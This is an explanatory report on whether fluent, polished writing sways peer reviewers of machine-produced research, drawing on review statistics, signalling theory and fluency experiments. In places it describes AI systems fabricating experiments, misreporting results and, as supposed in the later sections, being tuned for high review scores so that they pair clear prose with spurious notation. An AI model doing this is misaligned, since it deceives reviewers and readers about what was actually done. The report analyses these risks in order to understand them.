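# How surface polish misleads reviewers of machine-produced research

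## What reviewers are given and what they are asked to judge

In peer review, experts called referees read research before a journal or conference publishes it. Suppose a referee opens a paper on a new way to train image classifiers. The paper has clear prose, a tidy table and an average over five training runs, but it would look the same if nobody had carried out those runs.

The case is imaginary, but language models, programs that write fluent text on almost any subject, have made papers like this easy to produce. Reading the text more closely does not settle whether it is reliable. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that a generated paper is plausible, but somebody still has to check whether it is reliable.

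In this report, polish means everything that makes a paper look competent without bearing on whether its claims are true, such as fluent prose, standard structure, tidy tables, and a confident tone. Substance means whether the claims are true, supported by what the researchers did, and worth knowing. Some good writing bears on substance too, such as a full description of the method, because it lets a reader check the work.

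### How a paper gets reviewed

Machine learning is a convenient field for studying peer review because much of its research appears at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which publish their instructions to reviewers. ICLR also publishes the reviews, including those of rejected papers.

Each paper goes to several reviewers, usually three to five at ICLR, who do not know who wrote it. An area chair oversees the reviews for a batch of papers, leads the discussion and recommends a decision, which a senior area chair checks. Authors can read and answer the reviews before the decision.

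NeurIPS gives its 2026 reviewers a PDF with at most nine pages of main text, followed by references, any appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility. The conference encourages authors to submit code and data in a separate file, but neither NeurIPS nor ICLR requires reviewers to read supplementary material. NeurIPS warns reviewers who want to run the code that it may be unsafe and advises them to run it in isolation. It does not expect reviewers to verify every line of a proof, even in mathematical papers.

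A paper's artifacts are the code, logs, data and raw outputs behind it. A manuscript-only review uses none of them. The rules at these conferences allow reviewers to use artifacts but require little more than a manuscript-only review.

Reviewers have three or four weeks. ICLR's window for 2026 ran from October 10 to November 1, 2025, ICML's from February 12 to March 12, and NeurIPS's from May 29 to June 25. During those weeks, reviewers also have their own jobs and several other papers to review. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, a little over four each. The time spent on each review is less certain. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, assumed three hours, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) assumed two, but neither figure is a measurement.

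ICML asks reviewers for separate marks, from 1 to 4, on soundness, presentation, significance and originality. Soundness covers whether the methods are appropriate and the evidence supports the claims. Presentation covers the writing and how well the paper is set in the context of earlier work. NeurIPS calls these two criteria quality and clarity, and ICLR has scored soundness, presentation and contribution.

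So presentation is a legitimate part of the grade, and a reviewer who marks a paper down for bad writing is following instructions. One of ICLR's model reviews recommends rejection on four grounds, the last being that the paper is "imprecise and unpolished". The problem arises if a reviewer lets presentation affect the soundness mark. ICML warns reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, but that warning does not mention presentation. NeurIPS comes closer to addressing the problem by asking reviewers to comment thoroughly on technical matters and not only on organisation or grammar.

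Each reviewer also gives an overall score, which at NeurIPS and ICML now runs from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A reviewer who picks 3 for confidence is "fairly confident" but also states that they did not carefully check the mathematics or other details. Only reviewers who pick 5 state that they checked these carefully. Arbuzov and colleagues found that average stated confidence at ICLR held at 3.6 from 2023 to 2025.

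No fixed score guarantees acceptance. NeurIPS tells area chairs to weigh the comments and not to dwell on the scores. In practice, the threshold depends on how many papers the conference takes. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 5,290 acceptances from 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.5%. ICLR accepted 27.4% of submissions in 2026, but 39% of the papers that reached a decision, because many authors withdrew before then.

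Reviewers can make two kinds of error. They can approve a paper whose main claims are wrong or unsupported (a false acceptance), or reject one whose claims are true, well supported and worth knowing (a false rejection). Stricter reviewing will usually reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections, unless the reviewers also get better information.

### Machines as reviewers and as authors

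A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can follow instructions to write an essay, a computer program or a formatted research paper.

An automated reviewer is a language model, alone or with tools, that does a referee's job. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested automated reviewers that take a paper as a PDF and return a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and a rating. Human referees fill in much the same form, usually from the same evidence. An automated research system, often called an AI scientist, does the author's job. It chooses or receives a question, runs experiments and writes the paper.

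The line between referee and automated reviewer is blurry in practice. A detector classed 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a survey after ICML 2026 in which 22.5% of responding reviewers who were barred from using language models admitted to using one.

Machine-produced papers can be bad in quite different ways, and it matters a good deal which one a reviewer is facing.

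Some papers given to reviewers are nonsense. The program SCIgen, for example, generates them by filling sentence templates with random computer-science terms. A competent person who reads such a paper attentively will notice that it is meaningless, so if one gets through, probably nobody competent read it closely.

A fabricated study can have a reasonable question, a method that might well work and numbers of a believable size, even though nobody ran the experiment. Close reading is a weak defence because a good fabrication contains no contradictions. The reviewer has to ask for evidence that the experiment was run, such as code, logs and raw outputs, and ideally somebody reruns it. Occasionally the references reveal a fabrication. For its 2026 conference, ICLR used software to look up the references in submissions, had people check the ones the software flagged, and rejected papers that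 cited nonexistent works. An author who invents results but cites real papers would pass that check.

A paper may also describe a real experiment wrongly or too favourably. For example, the code may implement a different method from the one in the text, or the table may show the best of twenty runs as if it were the only one. Establishing that the experiment happened does not reveal these problems, so the reviewer needs to compare each claim with the code and the complete logs, including the runs the author left out. Human authors can also produce mismatched code and report results that the stated procedure did not produce, although Ma lists both among the new failures that AI-generated work brings. The speed at which a machine can produce such papers is more likely to be new.

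### The claim at issue

The claim to examine is that, with substance held fixed, more polish raises approval. In symbols, for a paper of substance *s*:

P(approval | *s*, high polish) > P(approval | *s*, low polish)

The claim that surface polish makes reviewers judge a paper more favorably could be tested by giving comparable reviewers two versions of the same paper, one rough and one polished, with the same experiments, numbers and claims. If reviewers judge the polished version no more favorably over many such pairs, the claim about polish is false for those reviewers and that kind of paper.

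Clear prose could even count against a paper, because mistakes may be easier to find in an argument that is easy to follow than in a muddled one.

Baumann and colleagues tested automated reviewers by having a language model rewrite papers in a way meant to leave the science unchanged. The scores rose by 0.45 points on average. This is evidence only about automated reviewers, so human referees need to be tested separately.

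People often confuse the claim that polish misleads reviewers with the weaker claim that reviewers miss errors. Suppose an experimenter plants the same error in a rough version and a polished version of a paper, and reviewers miss it seven times in ten in both. Polish did not cause those misses. Lack of time, expertise or access to the code would explain them.

The same caution applies to famous hoaxes. A journal's acceptance of a fluent fake is an embarrassing false acceptance, but nobody can say how much the fluency contributed without a clumsy version of the same fake for comparison.

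### How noisy human review already is

Reviewers disagree with each other a lot, and any effect of polish has to be detected against that disagreement. The best measurement of it comes from *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, by the program chairs of NeurIPS 2021 (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They picked 10% of submissions at random and sent two copies of each to separate committees with different reviewers and different area chairs. The committees did not know a paper had been duplicated, but its authors did, and were instructed to answer each set of reviews independently.

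The analysis covers 882 papers. Both committees accepted 99 of them and both rejected 462. Authors withdrew another 118 after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed about whether to accept the remaining 203, or 23.0%.

Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If both had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of them. The actual figure of 23% was about a third lower. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, and of those that one rejected, the other accepted 14.9%. Agreement was worst on the top papers. One committee chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, with three in common.

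Much of this is harmless. Many papers are close to the acceptance threshold, and the share of split decisions falls to 16.0% if near misses count as agreement. When the program chairs showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, the area chairs attributed the split to a borderline paper, with no real disagreement, in 48% of their responses. Other splits are more troubling. In some, one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method, that the other committee did not find in the same text.

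Beygelzimer and colleagues report a weakness in their experiment. Some authors focused on answering whichever set of reviews looked more promising, and for 50 papers they commented only on the copy with the higher score, which may have skewed the results somewhat. Still, the figures match those from 2014, when Cortes and Lawrence had about 170 of 1,678 submissions reviewed twice (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The two committees disagreed on 25.9% of those papers, and about half of the accepted list would have changed. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but the process did not become detectably noisier.

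More recent evidence is less reassuring. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a statistical model to five years of first-round ICLR ratings and simulated the conference with fresh reviewers. The simulation accepted 56% of the originally accepted papers in 2023 and 47% in 2027, compared with 32% if papers were picked at random. These are model estimates based on scores given before any discussion. Part of the decline comes from a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper.

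With reviews this noisy, some bad papers will be accepted however they are written, so a single accepted bad paper says very little about the effect of polish. Detecting that effect takes many papers, or matched versions of the same paper. Even a small effect can matter, though. In the simulated 2027 conference, 21% of papers had exactly the average score at which the acceptance line fell, so one slightly higher rating would put any of them above it.

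Noise and bias also respond differently to the usual remedy of adding reviewers. Write reviewer *i*'s rating of a paper as

*r*ᵢ = *q* + *bp* + *e*ᵢ

where *q* is the paper's substance, *p* its polish, *b* the weight reviewers give to polish, and *e*ᵢ the luck of drawing that particular reviewer. Averaging over more reviewers shrinks the luck. It leaves *bp* exactly where it was.

For the same reason, the 2021 experiment cannot show whether *b* is zero. Both committees saw the same prose, so if a polished but empty paper had impressed both, it would have been counted among the 99 agreements. The ICLR model has the same limitation because Arbuzov and colleagues define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers share, so a shared liking for polish would count as quality.

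## Why good writing used to be evidence of good research

A reviewer may have good reason to give weight to polish. Until recently, a person had to write the clear prose, lay out the tables and follow the conventions of the field, which took time and training. Researchers who had both were also more likely to have designed their experiments well and checked the results, so a reader in a hurry could reasonably start with the well-written papers.

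Treating good writing as evidence of good research works only if the two are correlated, and that correlation depends on how much effort good writing takes. Economists have a standard model of this.

### Spence's signalling model

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant will be but can see how much education the applicant has. In the simplest version of his model, education teaches nothing useful. The employer can still use it to tell who is productive, provided that getting it takes unproductive people more time, effort or money.

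In Spence's example, a worker in Group I is worth 1 to the employer and a worker in Group II is worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs a Group I worker *y* and a Group II worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else, so each worker does best by getting either no education or exactly *y*\*.

A Group I worker earns 1 without education and nets 2 − *y*\* with it, so doesn't get educated if the requirement, *y*\*, is above 1. A Group II worker nets 2 − *y*\*/2 with education, so gets it if *y*\* is below 2. If *y*\* is 1.5, only the productive workers in Group II get educated, and the employer's belief about them is correct.

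Now suppose Group I's cost also falls to *y*/2, while everyone's ability stays the same. Education at the required level costs everyone 0.75 and raises the wage by 1, so everyone gets it and it no longer distinguishes the groups. The employer pays each worker 2, but if 70% of them belong to Group I, their average worth is only 1.3.

Language models have done much the same to polish, by making it easy to add to unsound work. Spence's employer finds out after hiring how productive people are and adjusts the next offer, but a referee seldom learns whether a paper they approved was right. Worryingly, an outdated belief about polish can therefore last much longer.

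Writing can improve research as well as signal its quality, because an author who has to explain a method in full may notice a gap in it. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence, 1981) showed that education that only signals ability and education that creates it can produce the same pattern of schooling and pay. Similarly, the old correlation between good writing and good research does not show how much the writing improved the research.

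### How much a polished paper tells a reader

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a polished paper is sound:

P(sound | polished) = P(polished | sound) × P(sound) / P(polished)

The denominator counts all polished papers, sound and unsound. The following numbers are invented. Suppose 30% of papers are sound, and that 80% of the sound papers and 30% of the unsound ones are polished. Then suppose machines raise the share of polished papers among the unsound to 80% too. For 1,000 papers:

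| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and polished | 240 | 240 |
| Unsound and polished | 210 | 560 |
| Chance that a polished paper is sound | 53% | 30% |
| Chance that a rough paper is sound | 11% | 30% |

Before the change, a polished paper was about five times as likely to be sound as a rough one. Afterwards, polish does not indicate whether a paper is sound. A reader who still judges papers by their polish overestimates by 23 percentage points the chance that a polished paper is sound, and underestimates by 19 points the chance that a rough one is.

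Polishing the remaining sound papers would hardly help. Even if all 300 were polished, only 35% of polished papers would be sound. Many more unsound papers would make matters worse by lowering the share of all papers that are sound. With twice as many unsound papers, 80% of them still polished, only 18% of polished papers would be sound.

Polish can become evidence against a paper if unsound papers are polished more often than sound ones. That could happen if developers select their systems for high review scores.

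In the example, trusting polish is a deliberate inference that a reader can revise. Psychologists study whether processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information, also affects judgement without deliberation.

### Employers have already lost this signal

Testing the model on research is hard because nobody has a reliable list of which papers are sound. It is easier to test on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs such as designing a web page, because the site records whether the worker completed the job. Workers apply with a price and a short written proposal.

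Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a language model to measure how closely each proposal for a coding job fit the job description. Before such models were widely available, a proposal that fit one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Better-fitting proposals reflected more effort, and effort predicted successful completion. After language models spread, the fit of a hired worker's proposal no longer predicted completion, and employers' willingness to pay for a good fit fell sharply.

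Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written signal. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

The site had launched its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between how well a proposal fitted the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52% after the launch. The decline began in the first month and also affected people who wrote without the tool, because employers could not tell who had used it. Employers who had recently hired in the same field reacted most strongly, as Spence's account of learning from past hires would suggest. Referees get little such feedback, so they may react more slowly.

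### What changed in 2.1 million preprints

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues looked for a similar change in research. They studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post publicly, usually before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from the repositories arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

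The researchers had to infer which authors had used a language model. They took abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and had an OpenAI model rewrite them. They used word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites to calculate how probable each sentence of a later abstract was if a human wrote it (*P*) and if a machine did (*Q*). They estimated the machine-written share of the abstract, α, as the value that made its sentences most probable under the mixture (1 − α)*P* + α*Q*. They classed a paper as model-assisted if α was above 0.1.

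Liang, Zhang and colleagues had used this method in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* to estimate the machine-written share of whole collections. Their estimates were within 3.5 percentage points of the true share on test collections where it was known. They estimated that 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts were machine-written by September 2024. Their estimate for November 2022 was 2.4%, which roughly indicates the rate of false alarms, since almost all of that month came before ChatGPT's release. Kusumegi and colleagues needed to classify each abstract, and a method that is accurate on a collection may not be accurate on a single abstract.

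To measure output, they followed authors with at least four papers between 2018 and 2021 and counted their preprints each month from January 2022. An author counted as an adopter from the month of their first model-assisted paper. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to authors with no model-assisted papers. Across groups of authors, the rise ranged from 23.7% to 89.3%.

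These figures are probably too high. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) points out that an author who posts five papers in a month gives the detector five chances to flag one. The month before an author's first flag contains no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be quiet. The original study used that month as its baseline, which makes an ordinary month afterwards look like growth.

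Renault and colleagues showed the problem by replacing the detector with a meaningless rule that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find". Output still appeared to rise by 0.37 on the study's logarithmic scale, close to the 0.36 given by their reconstruction of the real detector.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the distortion exists but not that it explains the whole association. When they flagged papers at random at the detector's rate, the real detector still gave output about 13% higher. In another test, authors flagged in 2023 posted 17% more in early 2024 than in early 2022, though this comparison has no control group. A deliberately conservative comparison that included future adopters among the controls gave about 7%. They defend only the direction of the association, not a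 particular size or cause. A modest rise in output therefore looks likely, rather than one of 89%.

### Complex prose and publication

The dispute over output leaves the study's other main result untouched. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the language of each abstract with a standard readability formula, turned round so that harder text scores higher:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

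Vocabulary has a large effect on this score. Raising the average word length from 1.9 to 2.1 syllables adds 17 points, while lengthening every sentence by ten words adds only 10.

The researchers measured quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. They also used reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

Model-assisted papers had more complex abstracts in all four collections. Greater complexity was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of assistance, but a lower chance among model-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in the ICLR scores and in tests that counted promotional words. It was weak when complexity was measured by sentence length alone, so vocabulary accounts for most of the effect.

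The reversal is consistent but small. When complexity increases by 50 points, a large change, an arXiv preprint's chance of publication rises from 50% to about 52.5% if it is unassisted and falls to about 47.5% if it is assisted. These figures adjust for field and month of posting. Without those adjustments, the gap is several times larger, so much of the raw difference came from comparing different fields and dates.

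Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". Their data do not support this for referees, because they measured weakness by the referees' own verdicts. If elaborate prose had hidden a paper's weakness from the referees, the paper would have been accepted. The result does suggest that readers who skim abstracts can no longer treat elaborate language as a mild sign of a good paper.

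Several explanations fit the reversal. Authors with weaker results may have relied more on a model. Referees may have disliked prose that sounded machine-written and scored it lower regardless of the research. Complexity may also reflect how much of an abstract the model rewrote. Researchers would need matched versions of the same paper to separate these explanations, and those aren't available in a study of existing preprints.

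Detector errors are a less convincing explanation. The detector certainly makes errors, and its scores correlated at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector, and at only 0.15 to 0.30 with those of a third method. But random errors would normally shrink a difference between the groups, because they put some papers in the wrong group. To reverse the difference, the errors would have to follow a pattern, for example by falling mostly on human authors who write elaborately and publish less.

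The study's measures of quality and polish are a bigger problem. Publication is a noisy measure of quality, as the repeated reviews at NeurIPS showed, and a good paper in a slow field could easily still have been under review in June 2024. Complexity is an odd measure of polish, because making an abstract clearer will often lower its score. The study therefore concerns prose that sounds learned, which is only one part of polish.

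Its data are also old for this technology. *Science* published the study 18 months after the last preprint in it, and *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) reports how common the practice has since become in that field. If nearly everyone uses a model, comparing users with non-users will become less informative. The effect on research itself may be slower to appear. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that research was still following established trends.

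### Authors writing in a second language

Treating good writing as evidence of good research was unfair to some good researchers. Spence noted in 1981 that able people lose out when a signal is harder for them to produce for reasons unrelated to ability. A biologist who learned English as an adult has to work harder to write a polished paper than an equally good biologist who grew up speaking it.

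In the invented example from earlier, suppose that authors writing in a second language do equally sound work but produce polished papers half as often, so that 40% of their sound papers and 15% of their unsound ones are polished. A rough paper from this group then has a 23% chance of being sound, but a reader who applies the general figure assumes 11%. This mistake affects the 60% of the group's sound papers that are rough. On average, the reader gives a sound paper from this group a 28% chance of being sound, compared with 45% for a sound paper by other authors.

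Once machines have polished sound and unsound papers alike, a reader who has adjusted gives every paper 30%. This removes the unfairness, but mostly by taking away the advantage that good papers by fluent writers had. Second-language authors gain much more from help that makes their argument easier to follow, because reviewers can then judge them on their work. Such help, like translating and correcting the description of a method, improves the paper itself.

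Kusumegi and colleagues found signs that these authors benefit most. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89.3% among adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions and by 40.0% among those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names and addresses are rough guides to first language. The problem that Renault and colleagues identified also inflates the estimate more for a group whose papers the detector flags more often, so part of the gap could be spurious. The tests in the reply cover adopters as a whole, so they do not settle the matter.

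*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) offers some support of a different kind. Among 69,209 health informatics papers, model-assisted writing was associated with more globally distributed authorship. This is a correlation, and the paper does not present it as proof of better science.

Non-native writers of English would suffer most if referees treated machine-sounding prose as a mark of bad research. Liang and colleagues note earlier concerns that detection tools treat these writers unfairly. A referee who penalises suspected machine writing may be penalising someone for getting help with English.

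### Falling back on reputation

Reviewers who can no longer treat good writing as evidence of good research may look for another shortcut. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers will rely more on an author's pedigree and institution, which would undo some of the benefit to outsiders.

Employers on Freelancer.com similarly came to rely more on reputation. Cui and colleagues found that as the link between well-fitted proposals and replies weakened, the correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores, which summarise past work on the site, rose by 22%. They warn that such a shift may favour established workers over newcomers, although they found no change in overall hiring or wages during the months they studied.

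Reputation was also a poor substitute. Galdin and Silbert estimated that everything else an employer could observe about workers, including their reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. A researcher's record may be more informative than a freelancer's ratings, but there is no comparable estimate for research.

Conferences such as ICLR are partly protected against reviewers relying on reputation, because their reviewers are not told who wrote a paper. But authors can post the same paper publicly under their own names, where a curious reviewer can find it. Journals that show referees the authors' names lack even this partial protection. Newcomers would lose most from a shift towards reputation, because they can write a good first paper but have no earlier work to be judged by.

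## How ease of reading changes people's judgement

Psychologists have found that ease of reading sways even people who don't intend to rely on it. Their experiments seem to conflict, because people think better of easy texts in some but are more impressed by texts they can't follow in others.

### Statements seem truer when they are easy to take in

Processing fluency depends partly on content, since a coherent argument is easier to take in than a muddled one. It also depends on things unrelated to whether a claim is true, such as the contrast between the letters and the background, or whether the reader has seen the sentence before. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people are more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its source. They may therefore judge a claim more favourably because the colour of the type made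 it easy to read.

People have some reason to judge a claim by how easy it is to read. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, point out that ease of processing and truth often go together in the real world, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. Readers learned to trust good writing in much the same way.

Most of the evidence comes from research on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a statement as truer after seeing it before. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then later rate the truth of a list that mixes some of those statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated that repetition raises truth ratings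 by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The estimate corrects for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. This matters because an earlier review found significant results in 96% of studies, which suggests that many studies without significant results went unpublished.

Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which repetition made statements seem truer even to people who knew the relevant facts, and to people with an incentive to be accurate. But repetition does not reliably make very implausible statements more believable, and it has less effect if people judge a statement's truth when they first read it. Referees are supposed to do that from the first page, so they may be less susceptible.

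Fluency is the leading explanation of the effect, but there are others. Repetition may strengthen the links in memory between the ideas in a statement. *Illusory implications* describes another possibility, that people by default believe any idea they entertain and have to "unbelieve" it later.

These experiments vary repetition but not the prose, which is their main limitation as evidence about polish. A paper that states its main claim in the abstract, the introduction and the conclusion might benefit from the repetition effect, but nearly all papers do that, good or bad.

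### Needlessly long words

In the first experiment in Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), 71 Stanford undergraduates each read an excerpt from an application for graduate study in English. Some read the original. Others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced either a third or all of the nouns, verbs and adjectives with the longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, where there was a suitable one. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. The average was 0.67 for the originals, −0.17 for the partly altered excerpts and −2.1 for the fully altered ones.

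Mechanical substitution might simply have made the essays worse, so Oppenheimer also did the reverse, replacing the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. The 85 students rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 after reading the simplified version and 4.26 after reading the original. In another experiment, 39 students read one of two published translations of a passage by Descartes. Those who read the simpler translation rated the author higher, by 0.9 points if they knew he was Descartes and by 0.7 if they did not.

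Two further experiments varied how an essay looked but not its wording. When 51 students read the same essay in either Times New Roman or an awkward italic font, those with the awkward font rated the author 0.46 points less intelligent. But when 27 students read an essay either printed normally or from a printer low on toner, those with the faint copy rated the author one point more intelligent. Oppenheimer argues that because low toner is easy to recognise, the students knew why the page was hard to read, tried not to hold it against the author, and overcorrected.

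The samples are small, and some of the results are weaker than reported. The paper lists *p* < 0.05 for the main comparisons in the first experiment and the Descartes experiment, which means differences this large would arise less than 5% of the time if vocabulary had no effect. But the test statistics printed beside them correspond to about 0.09 and 0.06. The better evidence is that simpler wording did better in all three vocabulary experiments, which used quite different texts.

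### Difficulty can look like depth

The best-known evidence for the opposite effect is a lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", which Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to give in 1973. The actor knew nothing about the subject. The magazine Significance reports that the audience took him for Dr Myron L. Fox, a pupil of the mathematician John von Neumann. According to Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, the talk consisted of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. It lasted an hour, with half an hour for discussion. Its three audiences totalled 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. In a questionnaire afterwards they described the lecture as clear and stimulating, and none had realised it was nonsense.

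The Doctor Fox study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It didn't compare the lecture with a sensible one or a badly delivered one. Walker notes that over 90% of the audience said the lecture had stimulated their thinking, but nobody asked whether they had understood it. Peer and Babad, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, repeated the study with the original video and ruled out "educational seduction", the idea that the speaker had fooled listeners into believing they had learned something significant. People can enjoy a lecture without believing they learned much from it.

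Ware and Williams later ran a controlled version in which 207 students rated lectures that varied in how seductive the delivery was and how much content they covered. The ratings reflected the content when the delivery was dull, but not when it was highly seductive. The seductive lectures also led to better scores on a test of the material.

Armstrong wanted to know whether obscure writing also impresses academics. He first asked 20 faculty members to rank or rate ten management journals by prestige, and found a correlation of 0.67 between prestige and reading difficulty. Ten journals is a very small sample, and prestigious journals may publish work that is harder to explain.

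He therefore rewrote the concluding sections of four published papers, trying to keep the content the same. In the easy versions he removed unnecessary words, shortened sentences and chose simpler words. For two of the papers he also wrote a version that was harder to read than the original. He then asked management faculty to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7, and 32 replied. Over 87% of them had refereed for journals.

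| Subject of the paper | Easy version | Original | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and retail growth | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Payments for answering mail surveys | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Marketing of professional services | 3.5 | 3.6 | none |
| Queues | 2.9 | 4.6 | none |

The easy versions averaged 3.3 and the originals 4.1. More than half of that gap comes from the paper on queues. Without that paper, the gap is about 0.5.

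Armstrong took the results as modest support for the idea that academics are impressed by what they can't understand. But the harder versions scored slightly below the originals in both cases. The easy versions were also far simpler than anything the journals printed, requiring eight to ten years of schooling by a standard formula, compared with 14 to 17 for the originals. The faculty may have marked down the easy versions for not sounding like research papers, rather than rewarded obscurity. That would still be an effect of polish, because sounding like a research paper is part of polish.

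*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) provides cleaner evidence. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree, mostly a master's, and experience reading research reports. Each read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence announced a mathematical model, with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and made no sense in either abstract.

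Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. It scored 6.6 points higher among the 84 people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and 13.9 points higher among 31 people with degrees in other fields such as education. Among the 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, it scored 1.3 points lower.

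Some of this could be sensible. A reader who trusts that a published paper contains a real model may conclude that its authors did more work. That reader is wrong about the equation, but their good impression doesn't come simply from being unable to understand it.

### How one paper can benefit from both

The two sets of results are compatible if readers' judgements depend on how they explain the difficulty. Oppenheimer's students seem to have blamed the author for the long words. Eriksson's participants could have attributed the equation's difficulty to advanced mathematics or to their own lack of training. Oppenheimer suggested that his results would reverse if people came to associate difficult text with intelligent authors. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

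A machine-written paper could benefit from both clear prose and obscure notation. For example, its introduction might explain in plain, well-ordered sentences why a new training method should work, and its method section might then present a page of notation that has little to do with the experiment. Readers who had followed everything up to that point would probably assume that the notation was beyond them. If the introduction had been clumsy, they might have suspected that the author was confused.

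Eriksson's materials were close to this mixture of clear prose and spurious notation, because he chose abstracts that non-specialists could understand and added a sentence with a meaningless equation. He did not test clumsily written abstracts, so his experiment does not show whether the clear prose made the equation more persuasive. A language model can easily write both a clear introduction and spurious notation, and training on human approval could make it more likely to do so.

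### Results that shrank or disappeared

If hard-to-read text made people think harder, rough papers would get more careful reviews, and polish would do harm by making reviewers less careful. A well-known 2007 experiment seemed to show that it does make people think harder. Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre gave 40 Princeton students three short maths problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the problems in a faint, hard-to-read font solved 2.45 of the three on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in a normal font.

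Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Across 7,367 people, those given a hard-to-read font solved an average of 1.42 of the three problems, and those given a normal font solved 1.43. The original difference came entirely from one problem, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard font and 4 of 20 in the normal one. Hard fonts slowed people down, from about 50 seconds to 53, but didn't improve their answers.

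So making papers harder to read is unlikely to make reviewers reason better. The replications did not test how readers judge an author, so they do not refute Oppenheimer's own font experiment. But they are a reason to be cautious about it, because it was similarly small.

The reported effect of brain images also shrank when the experiment was repeated. In 2008, McCabe and Castel reported that readers agreed more with a news article about detecting lies with brain scans when a picture of brain activity appeared beside it, by 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the experiment ten times with 1,971 people. When they combined their results with the original data, the estimated effect was 0.07, with a confidence interval that reached zero.

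Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, reviewed the research and found little support for the claim that brain images are unduly persuasive. They also point out that an image can contain relevant information, in which case readers should find an article with the image more persuasive. The same applies to any experiment on polish, since a good figure or a well-organised table in a research paper can also contain relevant information.

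### Does expertise protect?

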